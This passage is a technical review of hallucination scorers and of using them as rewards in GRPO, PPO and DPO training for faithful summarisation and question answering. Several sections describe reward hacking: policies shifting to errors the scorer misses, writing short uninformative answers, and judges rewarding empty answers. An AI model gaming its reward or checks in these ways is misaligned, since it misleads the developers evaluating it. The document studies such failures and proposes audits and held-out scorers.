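| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.9% | 56.9 | 10 | 3 |
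| GPT-5, old prompt | 79.1% | 61.8 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 75.9% | 65.3 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 71.6% | 65.2 | 46 | 69 |

The judge with the highest accuracy in the comparison missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their two judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy, but one still misses about half of the ungrounded responses and the other rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones. A modest change to the prompt more than doubled the number of ungrounded responses GPT-5 caught, but also nearly quadrupled its false alarms.

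A scorer's measured accuracy also depends on how the errors in the test set arose. In the popular test set *HaluEval*, a language model wrote the hallucinations on request. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all five detectors tested had F1 scores above 0.8 on *HaluEval*, and one trained on labelled examples reached 0.996. On errors that models had made naturally while working from documents, every detector scored below 0.7. F1 also fell by 0.09 to 0.23 across the detectors when the source material exceeded 5,000 characters. A policy in training makes natural errors, so a scorer's result on *HaluEval* is weak evidence of its value as a reward.

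### Mistakes and disagreements in the labels

Annotators sometimes disagree about the same text, and some cases have no obvious answer. FaithBench's annotators could label an addition "benign" if it was true but missing from the article, like the year 1889 in the Eiffel Tower example, or "questionable" if its status was unclear. Most test sets allow only "supported" or "unsupported". Si and colleagues cite an audit by Seo and colleagues (2025), which found that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second set, HoVer, were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. A scorer with perfect judgement would therefore lose marks on about one example in fifteen, which is a bigger effect than the one-point spread among the leaderboard's top five systems.

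Annotators also overlook errors. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), RAGTruth's original span labels miss a substantial number of hallucinations, and RAGTruth++, which re-annotates 408 examples, has much more complete labels. When a scorer catches an error that the annotators missed, it is counted as a false alarm. This may explain some of the over-flagging that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on RAGTruth.

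Labels for whole summaries have a more systematic problem. On the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so the summary's label should equal the lowest of its sentence labels. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators instead form an overall impression and accept a summary when most of it is right. For example, a three-sentence summary of the Eiffel Tower item might get one day wrong. If supported sentences count as 1 and unsupported ones as 0, its minimum is 0 and its mean is 0.67. An annotator who goes by overall impression would probably pass it.

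Zhang and colleagues tested whether the human label for a summary correlates better with the minimum or the mean of a judge's sentence verdicts. They had five open models judge every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. The mean correlated better for all five judges on two collections and for three of the five on the other two. On *HaluEval*, for instance, the largest judge's correlation was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum.

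An error-prone judge would produce that pattern even if the annotators had followed the strict rule perfectly, because a single false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge would have to be wrong to produce it. They then checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five judges were wrong less often than that.

They also looked for errors in summaries that people had labeled faithful. Depending on the collection, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of these summaries. An annotator reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. The review was small, and some of the errors in *HaluEval* were scraps of website text left in the reference summaries rather than the result of inattentive annotation. Even so, a "faithful" label on a whole summary doesn't guarantee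 that every sentence in it has support.

This bias can make the wrong scorer rank higher. If annotators average, a scorer that also averages will agree with them more often than one that applies the strict rule. Scorers that report the share of supported claims could benefit from this. A scorer trained on such labels may also learn not to penalize one wrong sentence among several good ones.

### When LLM judges are too generous

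Language models' faithfulness grades can be even more lenient than people's. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared summaries written by GPT-5 with those written by GPT-4.1 under four prompting methods. People and G-Eval, which prompts a GPT model to apply a rubric, graded faithfulness using the same rubric. The five systems' average grades ranged from 4.96 to 4.99 out of 5 with G-Eval and from 3.98 to 4.42 with people.

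The judge also wrongly ranked GPT-5, at 4.96, slightly below a system that extracts important sentences and then rewrites them, at 4.99. People gave GPT-5 the highest grade of the five systems and the extracting system the lowest. In training, grades this close together would give GRPO almost no signal, and part of that signal would reward summaries that people would grade lower. These grades are averages over many summaries, though, and grades for individual summaries may have varied more.

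Malin and colleagues note that several earlier studies also found that language models call texts faithful too readily. That seems to conflict with GPT-4o's results on RAGTruth, where it flagged too many texts. The tasks probably led to different results because a model asked for an overall grade out of five tends to judge a text favourably, while one asked whether the text contains any hallucination looks for faults. The two results for GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding show how much the prompt alone can affect a judge, so a validation result applies only to the exact combination of model and prompt tested.

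### How lower recall can look like fewer hallucinations

Developers often report a model's hallucination rate as the share of its texts that a scorer flags. That share mixes correct catches with false alarms:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Take a scorer with a recall of 0.72, about the same as HA-GRM's, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If 20% of the policy's texts really contain hallucinations, the measured rate is:

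0.72 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.184, or 18.4%

This is close to the truth, partly because the false alarms make up for most of the misses.

Now suppose the policy makes two kinds of error. Two-thirds of its hallucinated texts contain a wrong name or date, and the scorer catches 90% of those. The other third contain an overstatement, such as "the tower will reopen on Thursday" when the operator only expects it to, and the scorer catches 36% of those. Together they give the recall of 0.72. During training, a text with a wrong date usually loses reward, while a text with an overstatement usually keeps it. The policy could therefore learn to avoid wrong dates but overstate more often. If it ends up hallucinating in the same 20% of texts, but only by overstating, the measured rate becomes:

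0.36 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.112, or 11.2%

The measured rate has fallen by almost two-fifths, although the policy hallucinates exactly as often as before.

A scorer's performance can vary widely from one kind of text to another. One of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, detected 84% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT, a set of claims from chatbot answers, but only 37% of those in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries.

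Correcting for the scorer's known error rates doesn't solve the problem. Rearranging the formula gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Before training, this correctly gives (0.184 − 0.05) / (0.72 − 0.05) = 20%. After training, a developer who still assumes a recall of 0.72 would get (0.112 − 0.05) / 0.67, or about 9%, so the correction makes the false improvement look larger. To get the right answer of 20%, the developer needs the new recall of 0.36, which they can't know without labelling some of the new texts.

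### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a reward

The scorer in this example caught 90% of wrong names and dates and 36% of overstatements both before and after training, so its recall on a fixed test set with the original mix of errors would be 0.72 both times. Training changed only the texts it had to grade. A scorer used as a reward has to judge what the policy writes after many updates that favoured texts it scored highly, and a test set only shows how well it judges the texts in that set.

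Scorers can do badly on new material even without that pressure. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares scorers by AUROC, the chance that a scorer gives a random hallucinated answer a worse score than a random faithful one, so guessing gets 50%. The large version of LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, scored 91.9% on RAGTruth's question answering but 60.9% on another dataset, HDM-Bench. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.1% on RAGTruth's question answering and 71.7% on HDM-Bench. A developer who compared the two only on RAGTruth would therefore have picked the one that did worse on HDM-Bench.

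Much of the labelled text is also old. RAGTruth's responses come from models such as GPT-3.5 and early versions of Llama, and today's policies write differently. *TPA* used Claude Opus 4.6 to label new responses by Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, but the 450 human labels available for checking Claude were for responses by the much older Llama 2. The kappa of 0.64 therefore measures Claude's agreement with people only on the Llama 2 responses.

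Training can also lead a policy to produce text that no ordinary test set would include. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that otherwise capable judges rewarded answers with no content, and that one training run collapsed as a result. These judges compared answers with reference solutions rather than with evidence.

### Checking the scorer during and after training

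A better method is to revalidate the scorer at several points in training. Each time, people label a batch of the policy's latest outputs, and the researchers recalculate the scorer's recall and false-alarm rate. In the example, this would show recall falling from 0.72 to 0.36 while the score on the old test set stayed the same.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* took a similar approach to evaluation, though it didn't train a policy. When the study expanded to five newer models, it rechecked its LLM judge on responses from all five and added a separate set of challenging cases. After replacing one of the models because of a new release, it collected another sample from the successor.

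Developers can also run a held-out scorer, one that is not used in the reward or in deciding which version of the policy to keep. Training never favours texts because this scorer rates them highly, so the policy has less opportunity to adapt to its mistakes. Suppose the held-out scorer catches 72% of errors of every kind and has the same 5% false-alarm rate. It would measure 18.4% both before and after training, while the reward scorer's figure fell to 11.2%. That gap would show that the policy had adapted to the reward scorer.

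The held-out scorer should not share a model family with either the policy or the reward scorer. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), judges rated their own outputs an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models. A judge from the policy's family might similarly inflate the policy's scores.

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Two of the models in GauntletScore come from separate companies, but on AggreFact-CNN they caught only 37% and 33% of the unsupported claims. Their balanced accuracy on the full set was 67.1% and 65.8%, while a third, general-purpose model reached 75.0% on a sample from it. Before relying on a held-out scorer, developers should test whether it catches the errors that the reward scorer misses.

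Human audits are still necessary because all the scorers might miss the same errors. An audit has to include texts that the scorer passed, because checking only flagged texts measures the scorer's precision but not how many hallucinations it missed. Given Zhang and colleagues' findings, auditors should also judge each sentence separately rather than the text as a whole.

Validation also needs to measure how often auditors agree with each other. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that act in the physical world, had two experts score 400 responses independently. It calculated agreement from those initial scores, and the experts then settled their differences to produce the final labels. If two careful readers often disagree about a kind of claim, a scorer's disagreement with either of them is weak evidence that the scorer is wrong.

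Models can reduce the work of an audit by pointing people to likely errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary, giving a reason and quoting any unsupported words, and people then adjudicated. This method is good at finding errors that earlier annotators overlooked, but not those that both models overlook, so auditors still need to read a random sample of the texts that neither model flagged.

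A small audit can detect a large drop in recall. If a fifth of the policy's texts contain hallucinations, a random sample of 100 will include about 20 of them, enough to estimate recall to within roughly 20 percentage points and usually to reveal a drop from 0.72 to 0.36. Detecting smaller changes requires much more labelling. Even with 500 labelled texts, the margin is about nine points, barely enough to detect a ten-point drop.

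## How the score changes the model during training

Many faithfulness projects use GRPO to turn a scorer's grades into changes to the policy's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm to train a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, but it isn't specific to maths, so developers can substitute a faithfulness reward without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### One step of GRPO

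Suppose the policy has to answer a question using a long news report about the closure of the Eiffel Tower. One training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The scorer checks each answer against the report and returns a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage.
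4. It adjusts the weights to make every token of an above-average answer more probable and every token of a below-average answer less probable. Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far the probabilities move.

The algorithm does this for a batch of prompts at once, then repeats it on new prompts with the slightly changed policy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, though many later projects use far fewer.

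The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, m is the mean reward of the group, and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the policy writes four answers of five sentences each, and the reward is the share of sentences that the report supports:

| Answer | Supported sentences | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
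|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.8. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04) / 4, or 0.141. Answer A's reward is 0.2 above the mean, and 0.2 / 0.141 = 1.41. The update makes answer A more probable and answer D less probable, and the rewards have no direct effect on B and C.

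B and C each contain an unsupported sentence, but they are not penalized because their rewards are average for the group. In a worse group, with rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the answer that scored 0.8 would get an advantage of +1.41, and the update would reinforce its unsupported sentence along with its four supported ones.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update also makes the three supported sentences in answer D less probable. Over thousands of groups, these mistakes partly cancel out because supported sentences appear more often in high-scoring answers. But the algorithm needs many samples to learn which sentences affected the score, so *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives each sentence its own advantage.

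### When the scores are equal or nearly equal

If all four answers had scored 0.8, every reward would equal the mean and the standard deviation would be 0. Standard implementations set the advantages to 0 in that case to avoid dividing by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute nothing to the update, which leaves only the KL penalty. The policy would learn nothing about faithfulness from these answers, even though the scorer found an error in each one.

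Equal scores are most common when the reward is all or nothing. If an answer passes with probability p and the group has G answers, the chance that they all pass or all fail is:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

This formula comes from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). With eight answers per group, fewer than 1% of groups are useless when half the answers pass, but 43% are useless when nine in ten pass. The share of useless groups therefore grows as the policy becomes more faithful. Sampling 64 answers would cut the 43% to about 0.1%, but would require generating and scoring eight times as many answers. A reward that counts supported claims produces useless groups less often.

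Developers can also avoid the useless groups, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several methods. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, detects groups with equal rewards and samples replacements. GRESO predicts which prompts will produce such groups and skips those prompts.

Answers that differ in important ways sometimes get the same reward. In an example from *TruthRL* (2025), one answer abstains and another hallucinates. A right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither gets an advantage over the other unless abstention has its own reward.

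Nearly equal scores cause the opposite problem. If the four rewards were 0.80, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.78, the advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because dividing by s rescales any spread to the same size. A difference of 0.02 between two answers may be only noise in the scorer, but it would affect the policy update as strongly as the earlier gap of two unsupported sentences.

Dr. GRPO, another variant, leaves out the division, so the advantages would be ±0.2 in the first group and ±0.01 in the second. This seems a better fit for a noisy faithfulness scorer, but it has two drawbacks. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used open-source implementation, warns that the size of the update then depends on the scale of the raw rewards. With an all-or-nothing reward, leaving out the division also shifts learning further towards groups split evenly between passes and failures.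 If each group has eight answers, a group with four passes gets about 1.5 times the weight of a group with seven under GRPO, and about 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO.

### Limiting the change

GRPO adjusts the weights to increase an objective, which combines the advantages with both limits:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[ wᵢₜAᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ] − βDᵢₜ }

- G is the number of answers in the group, and Σᵢ adds up over them.
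- Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and Σₜ adds up over those tokens.
- wᵢₜ is the probability that the policy now gives to token t of answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer.
- Aᵢ is the answer's advantage.
- clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A typical ε is 0.2.
- Dᵢₜ estimates how far the policy has moved from a reference model at this token. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training.
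- β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose the policy gave the token "Tuesday" a probability of 0.50 when writing answer A. The advantage is positive, so J rises as the probability rises. At 0.60 the ratio reaches 1.2, and clipping stops the token's term from rising further. For a token in answer D that also started at 0.50, the advantage is negative, and the gain from lowering its probability stops at 0.40. Because J uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping limits only the gains. If an update made D's token more probable, the full penalty would still apply and push the probability back down.

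The clipping rule comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates, because on one task the unrestricted updates left the robot doing much worse than a random policy. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

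Clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same answers, because every ratio is exactly 1 when the first update is computed. *DeepSeekMath* made one update before sampling new answers, and Hugging Face's software does the same by default. In such runs, a small learning rate, the setting that scales each change to the weights, keeps the changes small.

The KL penalty limits drift over the whole of training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as:

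D = q − ln q − 1

where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If both give it 0.50, then q is 1 and the penalty is 0. If the policy has moved to 0.60, D is 0.016, and if it has moved to 0.90, D is 0.14. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the larger shift costs about 0.006, which is tiny next to an advantage of 1.41. The penalty mostly restrains habits that move a long way from the reference while earning only a modest reward.

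Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. Hugging Face sets β to 0 by default in its software and cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary. Many of those studies trained models to reason about problems with checkable answers, where a policy can't score well without being right, but a faithfulness reward is easier to exploit. When Chen and colleagues compared penalty strengths, a policy trained with a β of 0.001 raised its reward by writing short, uninformative answers, and a β of 0.003 prevented this. Yet they used 0.001 in their main run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its general abilities held up. No single value is therefore likely to be safe for every model.

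The factor 1/Lᵢ spreads each answer's advantage over its tokens, so an unfaithful answer with an advantage of −1.41 gets a push of −0.028 per token if it has 50 tokens and −0.007 if it has 200. Long unfaithful answers are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones, while short faithful answers are encouraged most. Hugging Face's default now reduces this bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO removes it by dividing by a constant.

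### PPO and the cost of a value model

GRPO is a simplification of PPO. PPO compares an answer with a prediction from a second network, the value model, instead of with other answers to the same prompt. The value model takes the unfinished answer as input and estimates the reward the finished answer will get. Suppose it predicts 0.8 after "The tower should reopen on" and 0.6 after the policy adds "Friday". The drop of 0.2 lowers that token's advantage. PPO calculates a separate advantage for each token by combining such differences along the answer.

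In principle, this keeps supported sentences from being penalized for unsupported ones, but it is hard to train a value model that is accurate enough. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer, so the value model has to infer where the answer went wrong. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, and the computer has to store and update both.

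GRPO saves that memory but has to generate and score several answers to each prompt. PPO can learn from one answer per prompt, which makes it more attractive when answers are long or take a lot of computation to check. PPO was the usual choice for training chatbots from human preferences, but GRPO has since replaced it in much of the work on reasoning and faithfulness.

### DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs

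Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither a value model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences, but a faithfulness scorer can supply the preferences instead. The starting model writes several answers to each prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the developer stores a better and a worse one as a pair. From the group above, that would be A and D. Training then minimises:

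loss = −ln S( β × [ln(P₊/R₊) − ln(P₋/R₋)] )

P₊ is the policy's probability of writing the whole better answer, and R₊ is the reference model's. P₋ and R₋ are the same probabilities for the worse answer. S is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the policy stays to the reference model.

At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so the bracket is 0 and S is 0.5. The loss falls as the policy favours the better answer more than the reference does. The updates weaken as that gap widens, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. Basic DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 counts the same as one with 0.80 and 0.79. Developers therefore usually select pairs with a large reward gap.

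DPO takes the least compute of the three methods because the scorer runs only once, before training begins. This makes it practical to use a slow or resource-intensive scorer, such as one that searches the web for every claim. With GRPO, the scorer has to score outputs as fast as the policy generates them, and Chen and colleagues note that searching and checking can easily become the bottleneck.

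The drawback is that the pairs go out of date, since the policy gets no feedback on the errors it makes later. Chen and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, using rewards from the same claim-checking pipeline. They kept the two answers in each DPO pair within 10% of each other in length so that the policy wouldn't simply learn to change the length of its answers. In long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 53.4% with DPO and to 40.6% with GRPO. However, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with GRPO and only to 53.0 with DPO.

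Training on answers from a recent version of the policy probably matters more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary user requests with a reward model for general quality. Ordinary DPO raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%. When they generated new pairs from the current policy at every update, DPO reached 83.1%, compared with 75.2% for GRPO. DPO reached 81.6% when they generated pairs from a copy of the policy refreshed every ten updates. This "semi-online" version is easier to run because many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for each update. A faithfulness reward might behave differently, but the result suggests that developers can get much of GRPO's benefit from DPO with regularly refreshed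 pairs.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) appear to disagree. They report in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the choice between fixed data and fresh answers mattered little compared with the reward. But they compared five complete methods with different rewards and training data, and almost none improved significantly on the untrained model, which left little room for the algorithms to differ.

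### HARPO, a reward for good writing with a condition attached

A policy trained only for faithfulness can become dull and unhelpful. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this with HARPO, which uses GRPO to train a policy for both faithfulness and writing quality. HA-GRM, the scorer they had trained to mark hallucinated spans, supplies both rewards.

The hallucination reward depends on which parts of the answer HA-GRM marks:

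- 1 if it finds no unsupported span
- minus the unsupported share of the text if it finds any

In the two-sentence Eiffel Tower answer, the unsupported phrases "which opened in 1889" and "Friday" make up 26 of 116 characters, so the reward is −0.22. Correcting Friday to Thursday raises it only to −0.17, while also deleting the 1889 clause raises it to 1. The reward therefore depends mostly on whether an answer contains any error, but it can still rank a group in which every answer has one. Padding a flawed answer with supported text also reduces the penalty, which is a weakness of this reward.

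HA-GRM sets the writing reward by comparing the answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. HARPO adds this reward only if HA-GRM found no unsupported span, a rule the researchers call a selective activation mechanism. The usual alternative is a weighted sum. Yu and colleagues' version scales the writing reward to between 0 and 1 and averages it with the hallucination reward.

A hypothetical group of four answers shows the difference. One is faithful but plainly written, and its writing reward is 0. The other three give the wrong day, an error that takes up 5% of each answer's text. One of these three is beautifully written and has a writing reward of 1.

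| Answer | Weighted sum: reward | Weighted sum: advantage | Gate: reward | Gate: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, plain | 0.50 | +1.05 | 1.00 | +1.73 |
| Wrong day, well written | 0.475 | +0.95 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| Wrong day, plain | −0.025 | −1.00 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| Wrong day, plain | −0.025 | −1.00 | −0.05 | −0.58 |

Both methods rank the faithful answer first. But the weighted sum gives the well-written answer a large positive advantage despite its error, so training reinforces the error along with the style. Training with the gate discourages that answer as much as the other two. The gate works only when HA-GRM detects the error, because an answer with undetected errors gets both rewards in full.

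HARPO also changes the mix of training prompts over time. The researchers had 3,000 creative-writing requests and about 3,700 grounded tasks, in which the policy summarised a document or answered a question from one. The share of creative prompts at step t of a run with T steps is:

0.9 × cos(πt / 2T) + 0.05

The share of creative prompts starts at 95%, falls to 50% two-thirds of the way through training, and ends at 5%. The researchers reasoned that creative prompts give training a stable start because a pretrained model already writes fluently, and that keeping a few until the end stops the policy from forgetting what it learned.

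The most thorough tests of the method used Qwen3-4B. The summaries came from 831 documents, and the questions came from MultiHopRAG, a set of 2,556 questions that require combining several sources. The last two columns show scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that tests models on difficult user requests. The researchers didn't report hard-prompt scores for the alternative schedules.

| Training | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers (MultiHopRAG) | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
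|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Weighted sum | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |
| HARPO, constant mix | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65% | – |
| HARPO, grounded tasks first | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30% | – |

Training with HARPO lowered the hallucination rate on MultiHopRAG from 3.29% to 1.02% and raised the creative-writing score from 16.95% to 27.54%. Training on the hallucination reward alone cut hallucinations about as much but nearly halved the creative-writing score, and the summaries quickly became shorter and more cautious. Training on the writing reward alone more than tripled the rate of hallucinated summaries, and the summaries kept getting longer. HARPO's summaries grew longer at first and levelled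 off after about 60 steps.

HARPO and the weighted sum are closer than the summary column suggests. The weighted sum did slightly better on creative writing and on MultiHopRAG, where the difference between 0.90% and 1.02% is three answers out of 2,556. HARPO did clearly better on hard prompts and on summaries, where it produced about 9 hallucinated summaries compared with 31 for the weighted sum.

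Much of HARPO's lead on summaries seems to come from the order of the training data. When training used the gate but kept the mix of prompts constant, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations, no better than with the weighted sum. When grounded tasks came first and creative ones last, the rate was 9.64%, worse than before training, even though the gate was used throughout. The policy apparently drifts towards whatever it was trained on most recently, so ending with grounded tasks favours faithfulness.

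Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the table doesn't show how much the figures would vary between runs. Results from the other models they trained are somewhat reassuring. All five, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, improved on all four measures, although the smallest gain was only 0.18 points.

The bigger problem is that Yu and colleagues also used HA-GRM to measure the hallucination rates, a conflict they acknowledge. The rates would have fallen even if the policy had only shifted towards the kinds of hallucination that HA-GRM misses.

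## Training models to summarise and answer from supplied documents

In their 2023 study, Roit and colleagues measured faithfulness with the model that supplied their reward, as Yu and colleagues did, but they also had people check the summaries. This makes their experiment an unusually good test of whether training a policy on a model's scores makes it more faithful or only raises its scores.

### An entailment reward for news summaries

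The policy, the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, summarised BBC articles from XSum, the dataset of about 200,000 that Maynez and colleagues studied. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, but only about a fifth of these sentences follow entirely from the rest of the article.

Roit and colleagues began with ordinary imitation. They then froze a copy of the resulting model, which they called the anchor, and continued training the original with reinforcement learning. The reward came from the entailment classifier in *TRUE*. For a whole summary, it works out as:

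reward = (1 − α) × ln E + α × ln(P₀ / P)

- E is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. This part of the reward arrives only when the summary is finished.
- P₀ and P are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to the summary. This term is the KL penalty, and it becomes more negative as the policy comes to favour summaries that the anchor finds unlikely.
- α sets the balance between the two.

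Suppose a summary gives the wrong day for the closure of the Eiffel Tower and the classifier puts E at 0.02, so ln E is −3.91. A summary with the right day has an E of 0.95, so ln E is −0.05. The policy is now 20 times as likely as the anchor to write the correct summary, which makes its second term ln(1/20), or −3.00. It is as likely as the anchor to write the wrong one. With α at 0.1, the rewards are:

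Right day: 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × (−3.00) = −0.35

Wrong day: 0.9 × (−3.91) + 0.1 × 0 = −3.52

The correct summary still scores much higher. Because of the logarithm, the policy gains most by fixing summaries with very low classifier scores. Raising E from 0.02 to 0.20 adds 2.30 to ln E, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.95 adds only 0.64.

The training algorithm used a value model, as PPO does. The reinforcement learning stage needed no reference summaries, so in principle it could also use articles that nobody has summarised.

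The researchers trained two versions. The lightly regularised one had an α of 0.1 and sampled summaries at a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. The strongly regularised one had an α of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most likely tokens. Because both settings differ, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of α, but the researchers also varied each setting separately in further runs. A lower α and a higher temperature each raised the entailment score and moved the summaries further from the BBC's own.

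### What the classifier and the human raters found

The classifier judged the summaries of every article in the test set. Three human raters judged each summary for 100 of those articles, and had to answer "no" if a summary deviated even slightly from what the question asked.

| Version | Passed by the classifier | Rated fully supported | Rated as capturing the main idea | Rated concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
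| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Imitation, filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, strong regularisation | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, light regularisation | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| BBC opening sentences | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The filtered version imitated only the 60% of training summaries that the classifier had passed. It improved much less than the other two trained versions, which used the same classifier, so in this experiment the classifier was more useful as a reward than as a filter.

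The two measurements of faithfulness differ widely. When the model was trained with light regularisation, the classifier failed about 5% of its summaries, while raters objected to more than 40%. Part of the gap comes from the strict instructions, and the question was sometimes hard, since all three raters agreed on only 60% of the summaries. Even so, publishing only the classifier's figure would have badly misled readers about how often the summaries were fully supported.

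The classifier and the raters agree much better about the improvement, at 30.7 and 29.3 percentage points respectively. If the policy had only learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the raters' figure would have stayed near 27%. The stated margin of error for each of the raters' figures is about five points. It should be wider, because it treats three ratings of the same summary as independent, but a 29-point gain is too large to be sampling error.

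However, the close match is partly luck. With strong regularisation, the classifier's figure rose by 19.2 points and the raters' by 11.7. With filtering, the gains were 10.6 and 4.0 points, and the raters' gain is within the margin of error. The match also disappears when the results are expressed as relative reductions in unfaithful summaries. Light regularisation reduced these by 85% according to the classifier (from 36.1% of summaries to 5.3%) and by 40% according to the raters (from 72.7% to 43.4%).

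The remaining errors help explain the difference. By majority vote, raters found fault with 39 of the 100 summaries from the lightly regularised policy. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition, typically a name, number, place or role that the article didn't mention. One summary gave a man's job title, which Roit and colleagues say was correct but absent from the article, like the year 1889 in the Eiffel Tower example. The classifier had passed most of these faulty summaries, and the researchers suspect that it sometimes relies on what it learned in training instead of on the article. A policy can't learn to avoid errors that its reward doesn't detect, and because the classifier failed only 5% of summaries, its reward could drive little further improvement.

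### What the policy gave up

Summaries from the lightly regularised policy averaged 17.7 tokens, compared with 21.7 from imitation alone. The share of their words that appear in the article was also higher, at 75.0% instead of 68.9%. But a measure close to the average length of copied stretches rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words, so the policy wasn't copying whole phrases.

ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with the reference summary, fell from 45.3 to 41.8. This drop is weak evidence that the summaries got worse, because raters found only 23.6% of the references fully supported. A summariser that stops inventing details will share fewer words with references that contain unsupported details. Strong regularisation kept ROUGE-1 at 44.8 and the average length at 20.1 tokens, but it removed more than half of the improvement that raters saw.

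To find out how the summaries came to pass the classifier, the researchers examined 60 cases from the strongly regularised policy in which the verdict changed between two stages of training, nearly always from fail to pass. In 27 cases the later summary left out a detail, such as the suspected crime for which two people were arrested. In 13 it replaced a detail with something broader, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16 it changed the main claim.

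Raters judged the summaries more concise and better at conveying the main idea. But the questions favoured brevity, because raters had to say whether a summary captured the main idea and whether it avoided inessential details, and never whether it left out something useful. The ratings are therefore little help in judging how much the omissions matter.

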